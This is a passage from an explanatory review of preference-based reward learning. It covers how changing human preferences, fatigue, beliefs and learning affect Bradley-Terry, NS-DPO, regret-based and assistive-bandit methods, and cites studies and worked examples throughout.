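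Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from comparisons, even unlimited numbers of them, there is some case of hidden context in which it orders the options differently from their average reward. They also show that the fit gets this order right if the hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every option independently, and that variation satisfies a mild condition. Day-to-day moods might be roughly like that, but a steady move from sweet beer to bitter isn't, because it raises the rewards of some options while lowering those of others.

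The conditions matter in practice, especially the second. Hays and colleagues warn that the equivalence may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others, and *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that on an incomplete set of pairs the two rankings can differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. An option compared only with weak rivals has a high win rate, and a good fit corrects for that. RLHF compares replies to the same prompt, and far from all of them, so the theorem describes an idealised version of RLHF.

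Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Their method fits a spread of rewards for each option instead of one number, and a wide spread suggests that something unrecorded affects the answers. They tried it on the HH-RLHF dataset, where raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the reply accounted for 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness answers, 0.77 for the harmlessness answers and 0.53 for the two mixed together. A developer could apply the same check to a record that spans a year. A low figure would not show that time was the cause, and the check would find nothing in the beer example, because one fixed reward accounts for both choice rates exactly.

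### Fitting a reward that depends on the date

The direct remedy is to put the date into the model. A dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives every option a reward at every date:

P(A over B at date t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

Sports statisticians have used such models for decades, because teams get better and worse. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1994 analysis of sports results and lists the Glicko rating system as one of the methods that grew out of it. The data needed to apply such models to preferences may already exist. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often include timestamps, even though the standard training record omits them.

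A separate reward for every date has far too many unknowns, so every version of the model also uses data from nearby dates. Tian and colleagues weight each result by its closeness to the date of interest. In their error bound, noise falls as the window of dates widens and takes in more results, but bias grows with the square of the window's width because older results describe the team as it used to be. With the window width that best balances the two, 100 times as much data reduces the error about 6-fold, compared with 10-fold in a model where nothing changes.

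Tian and colleagues also need enough results to connect all the teams, and one week of American professional basketball doesn't provide enough. Their method adds games from other weeks, with lower weights, until every team is linked to every other. This is reasonable if teams change slowly, and they assume that strength follows a smooth curve. But it also brings back a mild form of the beer problem, because some pairs are linked only through a third team's results in different weeks.

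Son and colleagues brought the dynamic model to language models. They estimate the reward at the present date T only, and make each answer count for less the older it is:

weighted log-likelihood = Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

Here t_i is the date of answer i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. An answer from the most recent step has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 steps, and as γ approaches 1, the formula gets closer to the pooled fit. The method, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), replaces the two rewards with the policy's log-probability ratios, as DPO does, so it adds one multiplication to the training code.

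If the drinker who changed from lager to stout gave one answer at each of 100 steps and changed after step 70, then with γ = 0.95 her last 30 answers carry 79% of the weight. This weighting lowers the average choice rate for lager from 69.7% to 39.7%, and the fitted difference goes from 0.83 in favour of lager to 0.42 in favour of stout. The fit now correctly favours stout, but the difference is less than half its true size.

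Discounting does not help with the three beers. Every answer about lager and stout is early, so discounting gives all the evidence on that question less weight but leaves the choice rate at 88.1%. The fit still puts lager above wheat beer by 3, and only new answers about lager would correct that.

#### The guarantee

Son and colleagues assume very little about how preferences move. Let θ_t be the list of numbers that defines the best policy at step t. They require only that the total distance it travels stays within a known budget B:

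Σ ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B

A sudden jump in preferences can use up the same budget as a long, slow drift. This assumption gives a bound on the regret, the expected reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to the number of features and the square root of the budget, and inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of answers. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many answers, compared with 4 times as many for standard methods when the reward is fixed.

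The bound applies to policies that are linear in a known set of features, and it requires some minimum number of answers at every step. The number of answers grows with the number of steps, so if someone's taste changes at a steady pace, the drift budget grows in proportion to the number of answers and the bound gets larger over time. The bound shrinks towards zero only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of answers, as it would for a person who changes once and then settles. The best γ also depends on the drift budget, which a developer would have to guess.

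#### The experiments

In a small artificial problem with 20 answers at each of 100 steps, Son and colleagues held the true preferences constant for 33 steps, rotated them gradually over the next 33 and then held them constant again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. Ordinary DPO did worst of the methods they compared. A sliding window, which discards answers older than some limit, did about as well as NS-DPO when its length matched the final stable period, but it was more sensitive to a poorly chosen setting.

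They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of changing data, none of which recorded a person changing their mind. For the first, they used about 10,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset. One reward model, PairRM, labeled the pairs before a chosen step, and another, ArmoRM, labeled the rest. For the second, they gradually shifted the answers to survey questions from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. For the third, they switched from scoring helpfulness to scoring safety, either suddenly or gradually.

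When the switch came late and affected most of the pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on the newest labels than the ordinary methods. On the survey data, its accuracy exceeded 60%, while theirs was about 55%. It beat DPO by more than 10 points on the gradual move from helpfulness to safety. It matched DPO when at most 70% of the labels changed or none did, so a developer who doesn't know whether preferences have drifted would apparently lose little by discounting.

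Son and colleagues also tried writing the date into the prompt and letting the network learn how to use it. This barely improved on ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that the test date comes after every date in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate.

The experiments show that discounting can recover from a change of labeller, but under easier conditions than real drift. The researchers assigned pairs of replies to dates at random, so the early and late answers covered the same kinds of replies and the beer problem could not arise. In the switch from helpfulness to safety, they also set γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. A change at step 81 gives a γ of about 0.76, which reduces every answer from before the switch to less than 1% of full weight. The researchers also scored each method on the newest labels, so they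 assumed from the start that those labels were correct.

### What discounting costs

Discounted answers contain less information than equally weighted ones. The variance of a weighted average depends on the sum of the squared weights, so a set of weights is worth as many equal answers as

(Σw)² / Σw² = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

for a long record with one answer per step. With γ = 0.95 that is 1.95/0.05 = 39. Ten years of answers are then worth no more than 39, and if the true difference is 1, the standard error never falls below about 0.36. By contrast, 10,000 equally weighted answers would reduce it to about 0.02.

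This number is proportional to how many answers are collected at each step. A company that collects 1,000 answers per step has the equivalent of 39,000, which is plenty for a question about people in general. But an assistant learning one user's taste from one answer per step has the equivalent of only 39, spread over every subject the user has given an opinion on.

A single γ also discounts old evidence about every preference at the same rate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones. Her preference for factual accuracy hasn't changed, but discounting discards the evidence for it along with the evidence that she wanted concise answers. The paper's method chooses a reply to show a user and compares the user's rating with the one it predicted. If the error is larger than that user's recent average,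 the method becomes less certain about that reply's features and starts exploring alternatives, but keeps what it has learned about other features.

The method was tested on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models, with artificial changes of preference added. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than discounting and sliding windows, and about 4 points higher than always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating. Models that never updated did worse than choosing at random. When preferences stayed the same, the method performed about as well as always choosing the best prediction, so its selective approach seems to avoid much of the performance loss.

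Another approach is to discard the old record and infer the reward afresh from a few recent answers. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, note that a person's judgements may shift with experience, and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to infer the reward from such answers without retraining. They prove that a simple transformer can fail on a new person even with unlimited comparison answers. Adding the time the person took over each answer solves the problem in their model, because people decide faster when they feel more strongly. This depends on the link between speed and strength of preference staying the same, but raters also speed up with practice.

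### When the latest answers are worse

All of these methods assume that recent answers are more reliable. If a person's later answers change because of fatigue, the methods move the learned reward away from what the person wants.

Take again the tired rater whose picks for A fall from 73% to 62% although she still prefers A to B by 1. Suppose she gives one answer at each of 100 steps and tires after step 70, so that A wins 69.6% of all her answers. The pooled fit gives 0.83. That is also what it gave for the drinker who switched from lager to stout, although one of them still prefers A and the other now prefers B. The table applies different discounts to both:

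| γ | Worth in equally weighted answers | Fitted lead of A, preference reversed (true lead now −1) | Fitted lead of A, rater tired (true lead still 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled fit) | 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 39 | −0.42 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 19 | −0.87 | 0.49 |

Stronger discounting makes the fit more accurate for the drinker and less accurate for the rater. The dates of their choices would distinguish these two cases, since the drinker's late choices favour B and the rater's still favour A. But someone whose liking for A had really weakened from 1 to 0.47 would choose A as often as the tired rater at every date. Distinguishing that person from the tired rater takes other evidence, such as asking the same people again after a rest.

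Later answers do sometimes get worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, in seven batches over about two months. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped considering each tweet. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and exam preparation. Tweet length and labelling speed explained almost none of the decline, although the students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The study had only three students, and they labelled tweets rather than choosing between options, but a method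 that favoured recent data would have given the most weight to the worst labels.

The problem is smaller in shorter tasks. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* reports that a model of people's choices about self-driving cars predicted 70.1% of the early choices, 69.6% of the middle ones and 69.1% of the late ones. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made twelve choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they went along, while their views on pay and night work stayed much the same. The nurses might have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better ones, or they might have been tired or answering strategically. The study could not separate these explanations.

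Fatigue that only makes some answers random shrinks a difference without reversing it. Strain might do worse, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, for instance towards replies with intense emotional validation. If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they argue, the effect behaves like extra noise and tends to weaken as answers accumulate. Averaging does not remove a lasting shift in one direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no measurements of raters. If they are right, a discounted fit would learn the strained judgement faster than a pooled fit would.

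Selective forgetting has the same risk. The method in *PEARL* responds to surprising errors, and careless ratings are surprising too, so a run of careless ratings would lower its confidence in things it had learned correctly.

Son and colleagues say that they treat present preferences as the most important. They add that the weights could centre on any other date, by discounting the answers before and after it. A developer who thinks the rater tired after step 70 could centre them on step 50, while one who thinks the rater's taste changed would keep them at step 100.

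## When a rater's beliefs change and the reward does not

New facts can reverse a rater's answers without changing what she wants, as the safety test did for the man buying a pushchair. Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel by a six-step path along a cliff or by a ten-step detour. Each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100. If a rater thinks the ground is icy and the cliff path carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall, she values that path at −6 − 10 = −16 and the detour at −10, so she picks the detour. If someone then tells her the ground is firm, she values the cliff path at −6 and picks it instead.

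Suppose a developer knows that the ground is firm and assumes the rater always knew this. Her early answers then make sense only if she dislikes cliff edges. The fitted penalty is 10, and a robot trained on it would take detours around safe edges. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the ground is icy but the rater believes it is firm, her answers favor the cliff path by 4. A developer who assumes she knows about the ice can reproduce that lead only with a reward that has no penalty for falling.

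### Two ways to judge a clip

Beliefs also matter because a clip of behaviour usually stops before its consequences do. To learn a reward from comparisons of clips, a developer has to assume what people are comparing. Most developers assume partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ r over A − Σ r over B)

The main alternative is regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V\*(s) for the highest total reward anyone can expect from situation s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) for the expected total if the next action is a and every later action is the best one. Then

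regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

When every action has a certain result, regret simplifies to V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

The two rules can give opposite answers from the same reward. Imagine a delivery robot in a corridor, three steps from a door. Every step costs 1, including a step spent waiting. Delivering at the door pays 10 and ends the task. In the other direction lie two coins worth 1 each, one on each of the next two squares. The best plan is to go straight to the door, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. A rater compares two clips, each two steps long:

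| | Clip A: towards the door | Clip B: onto the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | 0 |
| Best total still to come | 9 | 5 |
| Regret | 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0 | 7 − (0 + 5) = 2 |
| Chance of being picked, by partial return | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being picked, by regret | 88% | 12% |

A rater might start by adding up the money on the screen and later realise that the delivery matters more. She would go from picking clip A 12% of the time to picking it 88% of the time, even though her reward had not changed. Fitting a reward to equal numbers of her early and late answers would make her seem indifferent between the clips, whichever rule the fit used.

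*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the regret model. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Someone who judges by partial return prefers the first clip, because only the scrape lowers the reward during the clip, whereas someone who judges by regret prefers the second. The two models also differ on luck. Under partial return, a rater prefers a clip in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket to one in which nobody buys a ticket, while under regret, a rater marks the purchase down whether or not the ticket wins.

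To see which rule describes people better, they taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van earns money by reaching a destination and loses money by hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The average loss, which is lower when a rule predicts the answers better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This is equivalent to giving a typical answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret did better, but neither rule predicted individual answers well. Both rules led to near-optimal driving with the full set of answers, but regret did so more often with small subsets.

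They also proved that an unlimited number of answers based on regret is enough to identify the best policies, while the same number based on partial return may not be. For example, a person might compare a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 to a safe option worth 0. If she always picks the higher partial return, she ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. She would give the same ranking if the win were worth only 9, even though the gamble would then be worse on average than the safe option. If she answered based on regret, her answers would differ between the two cases.

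Regret is harder for the rater to judge, however, because V\* and Q\* depend on how the environment works and on what the best behaviour would be. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less true of people with little expertise. A rater who gets better at recognising optimal behaviour with practice will therefore change her answers even if she has always followed the regret rule.

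### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people judge by regret and developers fit partial return, what do developers learn? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, answer that they learn the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is the regret of a single step with its sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. Both rules add up one number per step in each clip and pass the difference between the two sums through σ. The fit therefore estimates whichever number produced the answers, and the developer calls that number the reward.

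In the corridor, a step towards the door has a reward of −1 and an advantage of 0, while a step onto a coin has a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. From the learned numbers, a reader could therefore conclude that the rater dislikes coins, although she values them and objects only to the detour.

This mistake doesn't harm the policy if the best action scores 0 in every situation. The highest possible total is then 0, and only a policy that always takes the best action can reach it. Training can even be faster than with the true reward, because each score already includes the action's long-term consequences. In 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues shifted the learned scores so that the best action always scored 0. Treating the scores as a reward then worked as well as choosing the highest-scoring action at each step.

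A fit to real data doesn't guarantee those zeros. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted answers, so the data can't determine that constant. This is true of any Bradley-Terry fit. But the constant matters when the policy can choose how long a task lasts. In the corridor, waiting has an advantage of −1. If every learned score is 1.5 too high, each step of waiting adds 0.5 to the robot's total. A robot that maximises its total would wait forever, because delivering the parcel ends the task. If the scores are too low, every extra step reduces the total, and the robot may end a task that it should have continued.

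Knox and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. The policy avoided ending the task when it could follow a loop back to the same situation with a positive total reward, and headed for the end when every such loop had a negative total. Over 1,080 runs, this bias largely predicted when treating advantage as reward would change performance. The researchers reduced the problem by letting clips continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step. This gave the fit a reference point and moved the best scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

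Advantage can also mislead when a developer reuses the learned reward elsewhere. Suppose the fit gives coins a score of −1, and the robot moves to a building with two equally short routes to the door, only one of which has coins. The robot would avoid the route with coins, even though the rater would prefer it. The −1 reflected where the coins were in the first corridor as well as what she wanted.

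For chatbots, the mistake usually does not change the policy. A comparison covers one reply, and training typically treats that reply as a complete task, so the same reply scores highest whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. But an advantage measures how much worse a reply is than the best available one, taking into account the rest of the conversation, so it can depend on what the rater expects the user and the chatbot to say next. This matters if a developer adds up scores across several turns as though each were a separate reward.

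### Changing what people believe

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested directly whether beliefs about an environment change people's feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie past holes in the ground. Half the participants saw maps of dry grass and the rest saw ice. The researchers then randomly told people either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback:

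- They picked one of two routes.
- They corrected a planned route by dragging points on it.
- They placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan.

Nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan, so participants couldn't learn about the ground by watching. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. They report the effects in standard deviations:

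| Effect | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| "Stable" instruction on the perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| One unit more perceived risk on the caution of feedback | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| Instruction on feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Instruction on feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The effect through perceived risk was clearly different from zero on both kinds of map, and Shaheen and colleagues found no evidence that it differed between the three kinds of feedback. Replacing comparisons with corrections would therefore not solve the problem.

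Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the instruction's effect on the grass maps and about a third on the ice maps. Some participants may have taken the instruction as a hint and followed it. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but the slippery version still began with "BE CAREFUL!", which might have made people more averse to falling. The link between perceived risk and feedback is also weaker evidence than the effect of the instruction, because the researchers assigned instructions at random but only measured beliefs. They gave everyone the same goal but did not measure how much each participant minded falling.

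Raters also have beliefs about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge a clip by the advantage it would have if the system later behaved as they expect, rather than perfectly. For example, a rater might favor a fast route along a cliff if they expect the system to be an excellent driver, but not if they expect it to be a clumsy one.

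People recruited online compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. The people who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

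Of the 259 people recruited, the analysis included 46 per group, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. If the videos also affected confidence, this selection could have changed the result. Written comments suggest that the crash video lowered people's opinion of the car's ability. But watching a crash may also make people care more about avoiding one, which would be a change in reward, and the study cannot separate that from a change in belief.

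In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues tested how a rater's wrong beliefs about an agent affect its performance. They gave the agent a fixed chance of taking a random action and varied the chance that a simulated rater assumed. When the agent never acted randomly, it earned 7.92 on average if the rater knew this, but 3.47 if the rater thought half its actions were random. When half its actions really were random, it did best, at −7.36, with a rater who knew that. With a rater who expected no random actions, it earned −8.45, because it learned to walk too close to a cliff. But correct beliefs were not always best. When 10% of the agent's actions were random, it earned 3.11 if the rater expected none and 1.47 if the rater knew the true figure.

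Dandekar and colleagues say that raters should ideally judge clips by the best policy that training on those clips could produce. So as a system improves, the right answer to the same comparison can change even though the reward is fixed. They suggest showing raters the current system's behaviour at intervals during training. Answers collected this way will change over time by design, and fitting one reward to all of them would mix judgements of a clumsy system with those of a capable one.

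One response to mistaken beliefs is to estimate them along with the reward. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method that infers a user's mistaken model of how an environment works, then uses that model to learn rewards from the user's misguided demonstrations. The method recovered accurate rewards in a simulated grid world. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which the error in the learned reward depended more on how far a false belief changed behaviour than on how wrong the belief was. A rater who misjudges the ice but would take the detour anyway therefore adds little error. But as Shaheen and colleagues point out, feedback alone is often not enough to tell a false belief from an unusual reward. Their question about the risk of slipping is a simpler source of evidence, and a developer could ask it alongside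 the comparisons.

### Training raters to fit the method

Developers can also change the raters' way of answering to match the fitting method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they revised in April 2026, tried this with games like the delivery van. They taught participants the rewards and then steered some of them towards partial return and others towards regret. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target rule:

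| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant total for each clip | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
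| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the totals and training people in the same game worked for both rules, but training for regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation was too tiring, and those participants did report more difficulty concentrating. Every control group already matched regret more often than partial return, which also left less room for improvement.

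Changing the question was the mildest intervention. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw questions about immediate outcomes or good decision-making. Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect. In a later experiment with random teleportation, a question was meant to make people consider expected outcomes but moved their answers significantly towards regret, so a developer has to check what effect a new wording has.

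The smaller experiments provide weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The statistical tests compare individual answers, but each group had only nine or ten people, who together gave more than 400 answers. Answers from the same person are likely to be related, so they contain less information than the same number of answers from different people.

Training removes an error when it corrects a rater's false belief. Telling her that the ground is firm, for example, makes her new answers better evidence of what she wants. But teaching her to add up the rewards inside a clip may only make her answers easier to fit. After training in the same game, participants rated how often they agreed with their assigned rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People trained in partial return were often judging which path was better by a rule they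 didn't accept.

The test question changed as well. After training in partial return, participants answered which path had "the highest score so far" instead of which path they preferred. Anyone who knows the scores can answer that question by adding them up. The answers can be useful if the developer knows what the question measures and fits them accordingly, but they do not show that partial return describes the person's own preferences.

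Better agreement with a rule also doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. Rewards learned from the answers of people trained in partial return led to near-optimal policies less often than rewards learned from the control group's answers, even though the trained group followed the rule much more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what can be learned from partial return. Training people in regret in the same game improved both their agreement with the rule and the resulting policies.

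They say their methods changed how people used the reward but not the reward itself. They had taught everyone the same rewards and excluded people who failed a comprehension test. They also argue that if the training had merely helped one group understand the rewards better, that group's answers should have fitted both rules best. Instead, in the main experiments, each rule best fitted the answers of the group steered towards it.

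That is good evidence against one alternative explanation, but it doesn't establish that people's own wants stayed the same. The researchers knew the reward because they had written it into the game, and they did not measure participants' personal preferences before and after training. When people judge chatbot replies, nobody can give them a complete list of rewards. Telling raters to value brevity or caution could change what they want, how they answer, or both.

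Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting separate sets of answers under different rules, because each rule reveals different information. A developer could use the same design to help test their claim about the reward, by asking the same trained raters about immediate outcomes and about good decisions, then fitting each set of answers with its own rule. If one reward accounts for both sets, the training probably changed only how people answered. If no single reward does, either the raters are not following the assumed rules or the two questions brought out different wants.

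## When people are still finding out what they like

The woman who ordered a dish full of coriander is a learning person, someone whose reward stays the same while she finds out what it is. A correct description would have been enough for the raters who were wrong about icy ground, but nobody could have told her how the dish would taste to her. An observer has to infer her reward from choices that change as she learns.

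Most research on this problem uses records of actions, such as what someone orders, instead of answers to comparison questions. Two of its conclusions also apply to comparisons, because in both cases people choose based on their current estimates of what they like. Early choices mislead an observer who assumes that the person already knows what she likes. Her errors also depend on what she has tried so far, so they aren't random noise. Conclusions about what an observer can never find out apply less well to comparisons, because a developer can keep asking about dishes that people have stopped ordering. But someone who orders a dish finds out whether she likes it when she eats it, while a rater who prefers one piece of advice may never see whether it works.

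### Assisting a learner

The usual model of a learner is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A person repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward whose average she doesn't know. Regret here means the total reward she has lost so far by not always picking the arm with the highest average.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, added an assistant to this model. They have in mind something like a robot that helps a person arrange her desk while she is still trying out layouts. Each round has three steps:

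1. The person asks for an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen.
2. The assistant sees the request and pulls either that arm or another one.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward.

The assistant never sees the rewards, so it has to infer them from her requests.

An assistant can easily help someone who already knows what she likes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing. It can choose the option she has requested most often, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. But the same assistant can fail when the person is still learning what she likes. Suppose a listener's usual radio station is worth 0.5 to her each morning, and a new station is worth 1 on 70% of mornings and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. She first tries the new station on a bad morning, values it at 0 and goes back to her usual one. If the assistant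 also settles on her usual station, neither of them tries the new one again, and she loses an average of 0.2 a day from then on. Chan and colleagues prove that a learner who always asks for whatever has looked best so far can get stuck in this way.

The assistant succeeds in helping if the person asks for the arm with the best average reward so far more often than she asks for any other. The assistant tries every arm on a schedule that gets sparser but never ends, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most often. It does the exploring that she neglects, so her averages become accurate and the average regret per round goes to zero.

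People who learn badly on their own can be easier to help. Someone following a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift asks for the same arm again if it just gave a reward, and switches to another at random if it didn't. Without help, she never stops switching, because even the best arm sometimes gives no reward, so her regret grows in proportion to time. But if every reward is either 1 or 0, the assistant can infer the last reward exactly from her next request. It therefore has as much information as a player who saw the rewards, and can follow the best known strategy. A more sophisticated learner uses all her past rewards to choose, which improves her requests but makes it harder to infer the rewards from them.

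Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained some neural networks to assist a particular kind of learner and others to assist a person who already knows the best arm but occasionally picks another by mistake. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward.

| Simulated learner | How it picks | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant trained for someone who already knows |
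|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | Best average so far, with 10% random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | Gives uncertain arms a bonus, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

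With the right assistant, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The advantage depends on the assistant's power to overrule requests. When Chan and colleagues changed the rules so that every pick the assistant saw also took effect, the strategy became less attractive, because each signal now used up one of the person's pulls.

An assistant that ignored learning did more harm than good for four of the five learners. It also inferred the rewards less accurately. In a separate test, an observer watched five picks and estimated each arm's reward. For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed that the person already knew her preferences gave the true values a lower probability after watching the picks than before.

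### A simulated learner for every candidate reward

An observer who wants to allow for learning needs a way to calculate with it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, provide one. Their algorithm starts from a list of candidate rewards and gives each a starting probability. It also gives each candidate its own simulated learner, which begins with the same knowledge as the person. Then it repeats three steps:

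1. Watch the person complete one attempt at the task, and calculate how likely each simulated learner was to act the same way.
2. Raise the probability of the candidates whose learners were likely to act that way, and lower the others.
3. Score what happened to the person by each candidate reward, and let each simulated learner update its estimates from its own score.

If θ stands for a candidate reward and π_θ for the current policy of its simulated learner, the second step is

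log P(θ) ← log P(θ) + Σ log π_θ(action | situation)

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The third step is what separates this from ordinary inference. All the simulated learners go through the person's experiences, but they enjoy different parts of them and so expect different things next time.

Giles and Chan illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. Action A usually produces an apple and action B usually produces a banana, but with probability ε the person gets the other fruit. The observer sees the action and the fruit and wants to know which fruit the person likes.

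Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, and she chooses by the logistic formula with every reward difference doubled. At first she knows nothing about either action, so her first pick is random and reveals nothing about her preference. Say she picks A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she now values A at 1 and B at 0, and she repeats A with probability σ(2), or 88%. If she prefers bananas, she values A at −1 and repeats it only 12% of the time. Repeating A is therefore evidence that she prefers apples, and switching to B is evidence that she prefers bananas. A pooled fit would instead treat one pick of each action as indifference.

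Unlike her, an expert knows the odds from the start. The table gives the chance that an observer who sees two picks will guess the favourite fruit correctly.

| Chance of getting the other fruit (ε) | Watching the expert | Watching the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% |

When the actions reliably produce their fruit, the expert's choices reveal more about preferences than the learner's do. As the outcomes get more random, the expert has less reason to prefer either action, and at ε = 0.5 has none. The learner still reacts to the fruit she happened to get, so her preferences are easy to infer from her choices, even though reacting to luck makes her a poor decision-maker.

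#### The gridworld

A larger test used a 5×5 grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward square was worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4, so there were 25 candidate rewards, each with a starting probability of 4%. A simulated person moved around the grid, sometimes sliding sideways, and learned from the results. Giles and Chan ran the experiment 150 times for each combination of learner and observer.

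When the observer assumed that the learner's behaviour never changed, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. The error was largest at the beginning and shrank as the learner's behaviour settled, which supports letting people practise before collecting data. An observer that made the opposite mistake, expecting an expert to be learning, also ended up barely above 4%.

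An observer who assumed learning but got its details wrong could do much better than one who ignored learning. A setting called λ, which runs from 0 to 1, determines whether the learner judges an action by the rewards that followed or by its own estimate of how good the next situation is. When the learner's λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%, five times the starting probability, though this still left up to 80% on wrong candidates. When the assumed λ was most wrong, the observer did about as badly as one who ignored learning. In every case, the observer knew how noisy the learner's choices were, which a developer would have to estimate.

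#### When learners are more informative than experts

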